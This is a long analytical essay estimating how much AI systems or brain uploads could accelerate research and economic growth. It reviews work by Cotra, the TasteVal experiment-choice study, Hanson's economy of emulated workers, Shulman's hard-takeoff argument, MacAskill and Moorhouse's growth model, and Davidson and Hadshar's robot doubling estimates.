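In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, which is a reason to think that f is high. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and outside estimates of these figures had typically been too high. If f is high, the required speed-up in algorithms is below 3, near the middle of the range of 2 to 3 that Cotra uses.

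Smaller training runs also finish sooner. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second, roughly the theoretical speed of xAI's Colossus, would take twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, or five weeks at a third of that speed. Researchers at s = 1,000 would still experience those five weeks as almost a century.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes experiments. Cotra therefore treats labour and experimental compute as equally important, with an elasticity of 1. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives a factor of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra raises her estimate of the factor to about 10 to allow for this, with a wide margin of error.

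Cotra compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, a speed factor of 10. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. Staff there informally report a speed-up of about 12, close to her figure. But self-reports are weak evidence. METR (2026), which surveyed technical workers about their own gains, warns that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

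Cotra's figure also depends heavily on METR's. If overall progress was only 1.4 times faster and f is 0.8, algorithmic progress was 1.5 times faster and required only 2.25 times as much labour, before allowing for easy ideas running out. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead of 1, no amount of extra labour could more than double the rate of algorithmic progress at equal weights. Overall progress would then be at most 1.8 times faster at f = 0.8, which is still within METR's range.

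So the data don't settle whether thought can replace experiments. Suppose researchers really are ten times faster (s = 10) and algorithms improve three times as quickly. That result is consistent with an elasticity of either 1 or 0.5. But at s = 1,000, algorithms would improve 27 times as quickly as before if the elasticity is 1, and only 3.8 times as quickly if it is 0.5.

The division of work between AI and people is also changing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks the measure Tadepalli used, the length of task that AI completes half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months, somewhat faster than Tadepalli's figure of 131 days. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours. As AI completes longer tasks, people have less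 to do in between, so p, the share of work that AI speeds up, rises as well as s. If p rose from a half to three quarters, Amdahl's ceiling would rise from 2 to 4.

### Choosing better experiments

Researchers who choose better experiments may need fewer of them, which would shorten a project even if each experiment took just as long. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and human experts choose experiments.

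The study used eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. In each attempt, a person or an AI model acted as the researcher, designing experiments and interpreting the results. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each researcher had one H100 chip, which they could use for up to 40 hours within a total of 120 hours, and ran one experiment at a time.

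Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Their main measure is how much chip time a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Because the experiments ran one after another, this efficiency saves calendar time as well as computing power. If it also held for large training runs, work that takes experts ten consecutive three-month runs would take thirteen months instead of two and a half years. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

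Opus 5.5's advantage may come from knowledge or judgement, which a human upload wouldn't gain from speed. Another test is closer to the upload's situation, because it varied how much the same model thought. Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep working while each experiment ran, until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model then searched the literature more widely, made numerical predictions of results and set conditions for stopping an experiment early.

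The extra thought raised efficiency by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero. Efficiency also rose when the same model moved from low to medium to maximum reasoning effort. This is modest evidence that fewer experiments are needed with extra thought, and the increase in thought was far smaller than a thousandfold speed-up would give.

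A researcher who can predict a result may not need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same project. The simplest guess is that the next score will equal the last one. Some error is unavoidable because scores vary randomly, and the best models have closed about half the gap between the simplest guess's error and that minimum. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030.

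Experimental results vary by chance, which sets a limit that more thinking cannot remove. The strongest human researchers measured this variation early by repeating an experiment, then ignored later improvements smaller than the spread. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment, so its savings may have come partly from accepting less reliable results.

TasteVal's tasks are easier to learn from than most research. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the researcher knows what counts as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The tasks also use a single chip, so they don't test whether small experiments predict large ones.

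The final result improved more slowly than efficiency did. The quality of the best solution that models found within the 40 hours has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in 540 solutions that models submitted. The experts didn't invent one either, and 72 percent of their solutions combined known methods.

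## Hanson's economy of emulated workers

A company can run thousands of copies of a good AI agent, and with uploads it could do the same with an experienced engineer. Robin Hanson has worked out the consequences in detail, and he thinks copying would matter much more than speed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls it a myth that faster minds would greatly raise economic growth, though he still expects an economy of uploads to double about every month.

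### Making workers in factories

Because an upload is a computer file, a firm could train one programmer for ten subjective years, which takes less than four days at s = 1,000, and then copy that programmer onto as many computers as it could afford. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work. An upload would copy itself at the start of its working day, and the copy would end or retire after finishing its task. Many tasks would last a subjective hour, or 3.6 seconds at s = 1,000.

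Today, firms can build machines much faster than families and schools can produce skilled workers. Each extra machine has fewer people to run it, so it adds less to output than the one before. In Angle Journal (2015), Hanson argues that uploads would remove this limit because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines.

He had put numbers on the idea in an earlier model, which covers any machine that can replace a human worker. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard formula for output:

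Y = A · L^a · K^b · M^c

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents are a = 0.25, b = 0.5 and c = 0.02. Technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population grows by 1.5 percent, and the price of computing halves every two years, a continuous fall of 35 percent a year. The economy then grows at a steady rate of

(1% + a · 1.5% + c · 35%) / (1 − b − c)

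which is 4.3 percent a year, so output doubles every 16 years. Once machines can do all human work, the population no longer matters and labour becomes another use for computers. The term with a disappears, and c rises from 0.02 to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

The numerator becomes five times larger because cheaper computers mean cheaper workers. The denominator halves because investors can expand labour just as they expand other capital. But if computers stopped getting cheaper, an economy with machine workers would grow at 4.3 percent a year, no faster than the one without them. The model takes hardware progress as given, so we can't use it to estimate how much sooner better chips would arrive.

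The result is also sensitive to the assumptions. If customers still want some services from real humans, and those jobs keep a fifth of labour's original weight, the doubling time is 27 months. If all the exponents are a fifth larger, it is less than six months. In another version, technology improves with experience, so growth leads to more growth. The doubling time then falls from 16 years to 13 months when machines take over less than 4 percent of labour's weight. At 4 percent, growth no longer settles at any steady rate.

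### Doubling every month

*The Age of Em* reaches a shorter doubling time by two other routes. The first is based on how fast factories can copy themselves. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If making the other half also took three days, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If it took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks.

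The second route extrapolates from past jumps in growth, the approach Yudkowsky had disputed in 2008. According to Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum that year, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. He estimates that the two jumps sped up growth by factors of about 250 and 60, and concludes that after another such jump the economy would double every week to month. Dividing 15 years by his factors gives a slower range, about three weeks to three months. For the rest of the book he uses one month.

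In a review for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan calls this the book's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, starting with zoning rules. He argues that even the friendliest governments regulate a great deal, and that resources and good locations are scarce. If uploads were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at human speed. Caplan gives the historical pattern almost no weight because he thinks nearly all fantastic claims are false, and he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the economy's annual growth rate. In a follow-up for Econlib, he predicts that the world economy will never double in a year, whatever happens with AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which bottleneck no amount of technological progress could double in a year.

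Caplan's rule about fantastic claims is a weak argument, since it would have led a medieval farmer to dismiss the Industrial Revolution. His argument about bottlenecks is better, and in a reply that Econlib quotes, Hanson took the economic objections most seriously. Chip plants are a good example of a bottleneck because an economy of uploads consists largely of computers. The average plant in VerWey's survey took 682 days to build. An economy that doubled every month would grow seven-million-fold in that time, so investors would have to fund plants for an economy vastly larger than their own. Monthly doubling therefore requires plants that builders can finish in weeks. Hanson does expect them to assemble buildings quickly from modular units, which would wear out sooner than ours.

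This economy could also double without its technology doubling. In a comment under Caplan's review, Hanson explains that uploads would mostly produce what they need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and communication lines. Much of the growth would come from making more of the same things.

### What speed costs

Hanson expects an upload's hardware cost to rise in proportion to its speed, up to a limit he calls the top cheap speed. He estimates this limit in the "Scales" chapter of *The Age of Em*. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest electronic circuits switch about ten billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 circuit cycles to compute whether a neuron fires, the upload could run a million times faster than a brain. Energy and cooling could lower the limit.

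Beyond the limit, each extra percent of speed adds more than one percent to the cost. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson guesses that the cost becomes infinite at perhaps a billion times human speed. An upload at s = 1,000,000 therefore needs at least a million times the hardware of one at s = 1. If an ordinary upload needs 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, as in the more detailed of the 2025 reference models, then at the theoretical speed of the chips in xAI's Colossus cluster it needs about 14,000 chips at s = 1, 14 million at s = 1,000 and 14 billion at s = 1,000,000.

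These costs may explain why Hanson doesn't expect speed to add much to growth. The same hardware can run one fast upload or many slow ones, and for work that divides easily the output is the same. Speed matters when some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a computer can run 1,000 uploads at ordinary speed, and a project needs 1,000 subjective years of thought. The uploads can divide 990 of those years among themselves, but the other ten have to happen in sequence.

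| Uploads | Speed of each | Time to finish | Subjective years each upload works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 11 years | 11 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 years | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.1 years | 109 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 year | 1,000 |

The first tenfold increase in speed saves nine years, and the last saves about a month. The single upload also has to work for a thousand subjective years, but Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries. Ten uploads at s = 100 would probably be better, even though they need ten times as much memory.

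If the project included experiments, the single upload would tie up enough hardware to run a thousand others while it waited for results. It could move to a slower computer during these waits, but Hanson notes that such moves might be expensive.

### Why a thousand times human speed

In *Variations*, another chapter of the book, Hanson puts the typical speed within a factor of four of a thousand times human speed, or about 250 to 4,000 times. Two considerations push the speed towards that range.

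If the economy doubles every month, jobs change quickly. An upload at s = 1,000 lives through 83 years in a month, so it can use its early training for a whole career. A much slower upload's skills would be out of date before it retired.

The faster uploads run, the closer together they must be to hold a normal conversation. Two uploads at s = 1,000 can do so within 15 kilometres of each other. Light covers that distance and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which they experience as a tenth of a second. At s = 1,000,000 they would have to be within 15 metres. Hanson expects typical speeds to fall slowly as cities of uploads spread out.

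Some jobs would justify a higher price. One very fast upload could write every part of a complicated program and avoid misunderstandings between programmers. Managers would run fast for similar reasons, and so would anyone on a project racing a competitor. Uploads that handle physical objects would match their speed to their bodies, because small limbs move back and forth faster than large ones. At s = 1,000, the matching body is a few millimetres tall, so the upload could move its hands as fast as it thinks but could do only very small jobs.

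### Three centuries of research in a tenth of a second

Some readers objected that the age of uploads would end within hours, because uploads would invent AI that made them obsolete. Hanson answered in *Researcher returns diminish*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He thought ordinary AI would take about three more centuries at past rates of progress, or twenty doublings of the economy. If uploads arrived halfway, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months.

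Even this reply implies that 150 years of AI research would happen in ten months, which is 180 times faster. If half of the growth came from making more uploads, as Hanson thinks possible, the ten steps of innovation would take twenty doublings, and research would go 90 times faster instead of 180.

The objectors expected far more. They imagined a million uploads working on AI, each a million times faster than a human and a hundred times as productive as the average researcher. Only about a thousand average researchers had worked on AI at any one time, so they concluded that progress would be a hundred billion times faster and three centuries' worth would take a tenth of a second. Hanson lists several mistakes in this argument, some about the speed of researchers and others only about their number or quality.

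| Hanson's objection | Does it limit faster researchers? | Does it limit more researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware is expensive | yes | yes |
| Other fields gain as much | only relative to the economy | only relative to the economy |
| Researchers differ less in quality than they seem to | no | no |
| Most innovation happens outside formal research | yes, if only researchers speed up | yes |
| Progress rises with roughly the square root of researchers | no | yes |

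The strongest objection is the amount of hardware and energy required. A million uploads running at a million times human speed need as much hardware as a trillion running at human speed. Even if an upload running at human speed used as little power as a brain, about 20 watts, these uploads would consume 20 terawatts, roughly as much as humanity uses today. The economy would have to grow a great deal before anyone could devote that much to one field.

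Hanson's second point is that fast researchers would help every field that doesn't depend strongly on physical processes, and that fields with a moderate dependence could spend more to compensate. AI research would therefore not get far ahead of the rest of the economy. This affects how many economic doublings the age of uploads would last, but it gives no reason to expect slow progress in calendar time.

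Hanson argues that a researcher's publication record exaggerates their ability. If copies of a star researcher had worked on other topics, they would not all have published as much. People's abilities differ more in pure mathematics, but he thinks the field contributes little to innovation as a whole.

Hanson also believes that most innovation comes from people who build and use things, and that fields depend on each other's advances. Speeding up only the researchers would leave out most of these people. This objection is much weaker in the economy he describes, because the builders and users there are uploads too.

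Hanson cites measurements of how progress varies with the number of researchers as support for the square root. He adds that if progress rose in proportion to researchers, countries that spent more on research should grow much faster, and there is little sign of this in the data. He then extends the conclusion to speed, writing that doubling researchers' speed would not come close to doubling useful innovation. The measurements don't support this extension, because they cover only researchers working in parallel.

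The next table applies the corrections one after another, ignoring experiments. The last row starts afresh with a much smaller and cheaper project.

| Assumption | Research is faster by | Three centuries take |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 100 billion | 0.1 seconds |
| Researchers of average quality | 1 billion | 9.5 seconds |
| Square-root returns to numbers as well | 32 million | 5 minutes |
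| Square-root returns to speed as well | 32,000 | 3.5 days |
| A thousand average researchers at s = 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.6 months |

Diminishing returns alone would not justify Hanson's figure of ten months, even if he were right to apply them to speed. The cost of hardware and the experiments that both sides left out matter more. Five minutes is too short for a single large training run on ordinary chips.

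### Shulman's case for a faster start

Carl Shulman challenged Hanson's view of how developers would use the first uploads. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) expected developers to make uploads much cheaper at first by leaving out unnecessary detail, and then to struggle to find further savings. They would sell uploads once these cost less than human workers. Buyers would need months or years to get approval and reorganise their businesses. The economy would eventually settle into faster, steady growth.

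Shulman (2008) replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that once an emulated engineer cost less than a human one, the developers would do better to have their uploads improve the emulation software than to sell them. An upload could study an unfamiliar subject at high speed, then copy itself many times to apply what it had learned. A government could run millions of copies on the nation's server farms, and a private company could pay for hardware by selling games, music and books online.

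Shulman describes the feedback with three quantities. Let k be the total researcher-years spent on improving the software, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of uploads that one unit of hardware can run. Then

dk/dt = h · e

and e rises as k rises. He concludes that a large enough h produces an explosion. But in this equation, ten times the hardware only makes the same course of events happen ten times faster. Whether progress accelerates depends on how strongly e responds to research, which is the return r from the software models. More hardware does matter at the very start, when it determines whether uploads or the original human staff do most of the work.

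Suppose 5,000 engineers work for ten years to create the first cheap upload, and the project then gets enough hardware to run five million copies at ordinary speed. The copies add another 50,000 researcher-years in less than four days, and what happens next depends on r.

| Return r | Software twice as efficient after | Ten times | A thousand times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.3 days | 66 days | 20 years |
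| 1 | 2.5 days | 8.4 days | 25 days |
| 1.5 | 1.5 days | 3.9 days | 6.6 days |

At r = 1.5, the equation's solution reaches infinity after 7.3 days. Nobody has measured r for emulation software, but Hanson expects easy savings to come before hard ones, which suggests that r would fall over time.

The equation also treats a researcher-year as equally useful no matter how many people work at once. If the rate of progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, five million copies make progress only 32 times as fast as the original 5,000 engineers, not 1,000 times. The project could avoid this penalty by running 5,000 uploads at s = 1,000 on the same hardware.

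Emulation software would suit fast researchers unusually well, because many of its tests consist of running uploads, which can be sped up too. To check that a version of a mind that needs less computing power stays sane for a subjective year, the engineers could run it at s = 1,000 for about nine hours. They would still have to wait for new measurements of living brains.

Hanson objected mainly to the idea that one project could pull far ahead of its rivals. He argued that profits don't by themselves help a company find the next improvement, and that rivals could raise money and invest too. Yudkowsky answered that whoever had the cheapest uploads would get the cheapest research. Their dispute matters more for who would hold power than for the pace of technology, which could be just as fast with several projects as with one.

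### Spare hardware and the first upload

Shulman's scenario needs enough computers to run millions of uploads soon after the first one works. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines when such a surplus of computers would exist for AI. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of Shulman and Sandberg's conference talk, applies the argument to uploads too.

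If computing power is the last thing missing, the first upload will run on the largest machine its developers can afford, with nothing left over for copies or extra speed. Further progress will have to wait for more hardware. If knowledge of the brain is the last thing missing, computers will have kept getting cheaper. If the first upload comes twenty years after the hardware became affordable, and the price of computing halves every two years, the same money buys a thousand uploads on the first day, or one at s = 1,000. Salamon (2011) made the same point about the speed of AI. Change would therefore be gradual if uploading succeeded early and abrupt if it succeeded late.

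In *Billion Dollar Bots*, the economist James Miller (2008) described how the first upload might come early. A project with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, enough to show that the upload worked even if it thought ten times more slowly than a person. Everyone would then have years of warning before uploads became cheap.

At present, knowledge of the brain seems scarcer than computing power. Colossus could in theory run seven uploads of the kind described above, but nobody has emulated even a worm. If the first human upload came in 2048, as Schons guesses, and the price of computing halved every two years until then, a cluster that cost as much as Colossus could in theory run about 15,000 uploads at ordinary speed or 15 at s = 1,000, though real machines would run fewer.

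### Hanson's forecast for ordinary AI

Hanson estimated that ordinary AI would take two to four centuries to reach human-level ability. He asked researchers how far their own fields had moved towards that level, and they typically answered 5 to 10 percent in twenty years. He assumed that this pace would continue, and expected AI to be less than halfway there when the first uploads arrived.

The forecast has fared badly. By late 2026, a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and AI was writing most of the code at a leading AI company, while human uploads still seemed decades away. AI can't yet do every job, but even researchers with long timelines have rejected Hanson's method. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu disagree with extrapolating from the small share of the economy that AI has automated, which would also give a timeline of centuries.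 Hanson had also expected slower hardware progress to hold AI back, but AI chips' performance per dollar has kept pace with Moore's law.

His claim that other fields would keep up with AI research has also had a first test. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and nothing comparable has happened to the economy as a whole. But today's AI is much better at programming than at most other work. Uploads would be as good as people at every job, so they might speed up the economy more evenly.

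If AI comes first, there may never be an age dominated by uploads, and Hanson's count of ten doublings no longer applies. The hardware needed to run minds faster and the square-root returns to extra researchers don't depend on his forecast. His growth model doesn't either, because it requires only that factories can make workers, whether uploads or AI systems.

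## A century of technology in a decade, and the machines it would need

Uploads or AI systems would make thought abundant across the economy, and research would run short of its other inputs. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate how much extra research it would take to make a century of technological progress in ten years. They have AI researchers in mind, but their model counts only the amount of research done, so it also applies to uploads.

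If the years from 1925 to 2025 were squeezed into a decade starting in 1925, astronauts would walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours.

### How much research a century takes

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the growth law, with A as the productivity of the whole economy, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. At that β, every doubling of productivity makes further growth about five times harder to achieve. Research effort has been growing by about 4 percent a year, which in the long run supports productivity growth of

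λ · 4% / β = 0.75 · 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

A century at this rate raises productivity about 3.5-fold.

For growth to be ten times faster, effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. It then has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4, because ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. By the end of the decade, effort is about 620 times its starting level. If it rises steadily without the initial jump, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it has to roughly double every year, a thousandfold increase in all. (Solving the growth law in continuous time gives 81 years of progress for that increase, so effort would have to grow slightly faster.)

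They expect AI to supply far more than this. They estimate that the amount of research AI can do is growing at least 25-fold a year. In their cautious scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined. Research effort still rises ten-million-fold over the following decade, enough for more than three centuries of progress.

Uploads running at a fixed speed would increase research effort once instead of making it grow continually. If effort rose a thousandfold on the first day and then stayed constant, progress would start out 178 times faster than today, and the first year would bring 62 years' worth. But further progress would get harder so quickly that the whole decade would bring only 133 years' worth.

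### Experiments that have to run in sequence

So far the model assumes that extra researchers always find something useful to do. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse take Trammell's point about work that is hard to divide to its limit, where extra researchers can do little but wait for experiments. They replace the growth law with

g = θ · ln(S)

and choose the units of S so that 1 percent more effort currently produces 0.75 percent more growth, as before. If effort rises by a factor x, growth is then 1 + 0.75 · ln(x) times today's rate.

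The two laws agree for small changes but differ widely for large ones. A thousandfold increase in effort makes progress 6.2 times faster instead of 178 times, and a millionfold increase makes it 11.4 times faster. The ten-million-fold increase in the cautious scenario makes it only 13 times faster.

That is still more than ten, but this version leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear once difficulty is included. Restoring β = 2.4 cuts the cautious scenario from three centuries of progress in a decade to about 38 years.

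The logarithm is only one possible model, and nobody has measured whether research follows it. Like Trammell's ceiling, it also describes the effect of adding researchers better than the effect of speeding them up.

### Thought without equipment

MacAskill and Moorhouse also extend their model to equipment. Research effort becomes

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

where C is thought and P is everything physical that research needs, including laboratory work by hand. The exponents come from American research spending, about 70 percent of which pays for labour.

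If thought rises a thousandfold and P stays fixed, effort rises by a factor of 1,000^0.7, or about 126. With λ = 0.75, progress is then about 38 times faster at first, compared with 178 times if equipment also rose a thousandfold. At constant effort, ten years produce 84 years of progress, and a century of progress takes 17 years.

These figures are calculated as if a thousandfold speed-up were the same as having a thousand times as many researchers. If faster researchers avoided the duplication penalty entirely, progress would start out 126 times faster, and a century's worth would take five years.

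MacAskill and Moorhouse work out how much extra thought would make up for the fixed equipment. The initial jump has to be 3.73 times larger, about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and thought then has to grow by 57 percent a year instead of 40 percent. Over the decade, the total increase is about 7,400-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is only a thousandth of the increase in their cautious scenario.

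This reassuring result depends on the formula's assumption that the elasticity of substitution between thought and equipment is exactly 1. Under that assumption, a laboratory that lost half its equipment could keep up its old pace with 35 percent more thought. If it lost all but a thousandth, it would need only 19 times as much thought. A theorist might manage with so little equipment, but a company testing drugs on cells would have too few cells to run its tests.

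The table applies the substitution formula used earlier, with thought weighted 0.7, to other elasticities. In each row, thought rises a thousandfold and equipment stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Effort rises by | Progress at first is faster by | Most that effort could ever rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 38 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 31 | 13 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At σ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in thought achieves all but a fraction of a percent of the possible gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse's extra factor of ten, or even an extra factor of a million, would add almost nothing.

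Nobody has a good estimate of σ for research as a whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite Young's finding that the elasticity between capital and labour in ordinary production is about 0.4 to 0.5. Research may be more flexible than a factory, because a scientist can choose a different experiment. But for AI research, one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates was close to zero.

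### Spending the savings on equipment

The economist Benjamin Jones questions the fixed exponents in another way. In his model, from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and machines do some of them. The gain from better machines depends on the share of tasks they do, how well they do them and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

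In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, 1 percent more thought always adds 0.7 percent to effort. In Jones's model, the benefit of making machines 1 percent better equals their share of research spending, which shrinks as they improve. The benefit of more thought shrinks in the same way in the table above. At σ = 0.5, after a thousandfold increase in thought, 1 percent more adds only about 0.002 percent to effort.

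Jones's model also gives a reason for optimism, because laboratories in it can shift their spending. If thought became almost free, a laboratory that used to spend 30 percent of its budget on equipment could spend all of it that way and buy 3.3 times as much. At σ = 0.5, effort would then rise 11-fold instead of 3.3-fold, and progress would initially be about six times as fast instead of 2.5 times.

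Jones assumes that prices stay the same while laboratories shift their spending. He defends this by noting that research makes up only about 3 percent of the economy. That leaves room to buy more equipment, at least where suppliers can deliver it quickly. A lithography machine or a particle accelerator would still take years to deliver.

### Whether slow fields hold back fast ones

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that a century's worth of progress could happen despite the shortage of experiments, because overall progress is an average across fields. They say it could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy areas like computational biology, even if medicine and particle physics did not advance.

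This works for a count of discoveries but less well for the economy, which is what A measures in their model. As a field becomes more productive, its products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Farming has become so productive that it now accounts for less than 1 percent of American output, and even a very large improvement would add little. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that this effect complicates their average.

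Jones and Tonetti model every task in the economy as a link in a chain, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. If the economy could do all tasks but one in unlimited amounts, total output would still be no larger than the output of the last task. They model the production of ideas the same way.

Their simulations, which they call preliminary, are based on how quickly American industries automated in the past. If AI follows the past pattern of business in general, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

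The weak links would depend on who does the thinking. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Uploads could make that decision as quickly as they do everything else. Their weak links would be mostly physical, so the next question is how fast the supply of machines could grow.

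Researchers also disagree about how much weak links matter in the long run. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's result with the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which growth can still explode if automation spreads fast enough.

### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine the supply of machines in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect physical production to speed up in three stages.

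Growth in physical output would begin with human workers. An AI could watch manual workers through cameras and microphones, advise each of them as they work and coordinate thousands of them on one project. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers would become about twice as productive and that better-run firms would triple output again. The number of manual workers might also double, since knowledge workers would need other jobs. Together, these changes would increase physical output roughly tenfold. Uploads could start directing workers this way at once, because doing so requires no new machines beyond cheap sensors.

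But people can only work so efficiently, so the next stage is factories in which robots do everything, including making more robots. Together, the factories would have to make every part they contain, but no single robot would have to copy itself. In the last stage, very small machines would build things from the molecular scale up. Smaller things are generally faster to build, which is one reason bacteria multiply faster than mice.

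Today's robots are nowhere near this. Davidson and Hadshar note that the number of robots in the world last took six years to double. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. At that slightly slower rate, doubling takes eight years.

A determined country can add robots faster. China Daily (2025) reports that China's stock of industrial robots rose from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024. China also installed 59 percent of the world's new robots in 2025, but Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) gives a forecast that the Chinese market will grow only 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029.

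These numbers reflect customer demand at prices that include the cost of plenty of human labour. They don't show how quickly robots could multiply if robots did all the work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that today's physical technology, directed by abundant AI thought, could double the number of robots in about a year.

One way to estimate how quickly industry could double its buildings and machines is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If they had produced only buildings and machines, doubling their stock would have taken about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI would shorten this by a factor of two to four. They also think that labour costs and the time it takes to build complex factories would lengthen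 it, though running factories day and night would partly offset this.

The comparison counts only the manufacturers' own capital. A growing robot industry would also need mines, power stations and transport, which require a lot of capital per dollar of output. One year therefore looks optimistic unless existing mines and power stations have plenty of spare capacity.

The other way is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive per hour as the average person could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

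That price assumes the maker can spread the cost of its factory over about ten years. For the number of robots to double every year, the number of factories must double too, and makers must recover the cost of each one within about a year, which makes each robot more expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because today's prices include paid human thinking that AI would replace. They trust this method less than the first. At the end of their appendix they put the initial doubling time at "a few years", which seems the safer reading of their evidence.

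### How quickly the doubling speeds up

Robots would multiply faster if they got cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times to halve their cost, which would also halve the doubling time. For the economy as a whole, they take a figure of three doublings from Bloom and colleagues.

Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three half a year each, and so on. After five and a quarter years, there are 512 times as many robots, and the next doubling takes about six and a half weeks. That is not far from the monthly doubling Hanson expects of an economy of uploads. If costs halve only after every five doublings, rather than every three, reaching the same speed takes almost nine years.

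Bloom and colleagues measured how many times research effort, rather than production, had to double, so the calculation that borrows their figure assumes that research on robots grows as fast as the number of robots. Abundant thought might make that easy, but research on robots also needs its own equipment.

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to judge how fast doubling could eventually become. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks under good conditions, and fruit flies in days, so complicated things that copy themselves can multiply that quickly. But rats find their food ready-made, while self-copying machines would also have to build chip plants.

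If thought and equipment are complements, the supply of equipment matters enormously for research. The next table shows the progress made in a decade, measured in years at today's pace. Thought again rises a thousandfold and stays there, and λ and β have MacAskill and Moorhouse's values.

| Elasticity σ | Equipment fixed | Equipment doubles every six years | Equipment doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
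| 1 | 84 years | 88 years | 111 years |
| 0.8 | 53 years | 62 years | 105 years |
| 0.5 | 18 years | 26 years | 95 years |
| 0 | 9 years | 13 years | 81 years |

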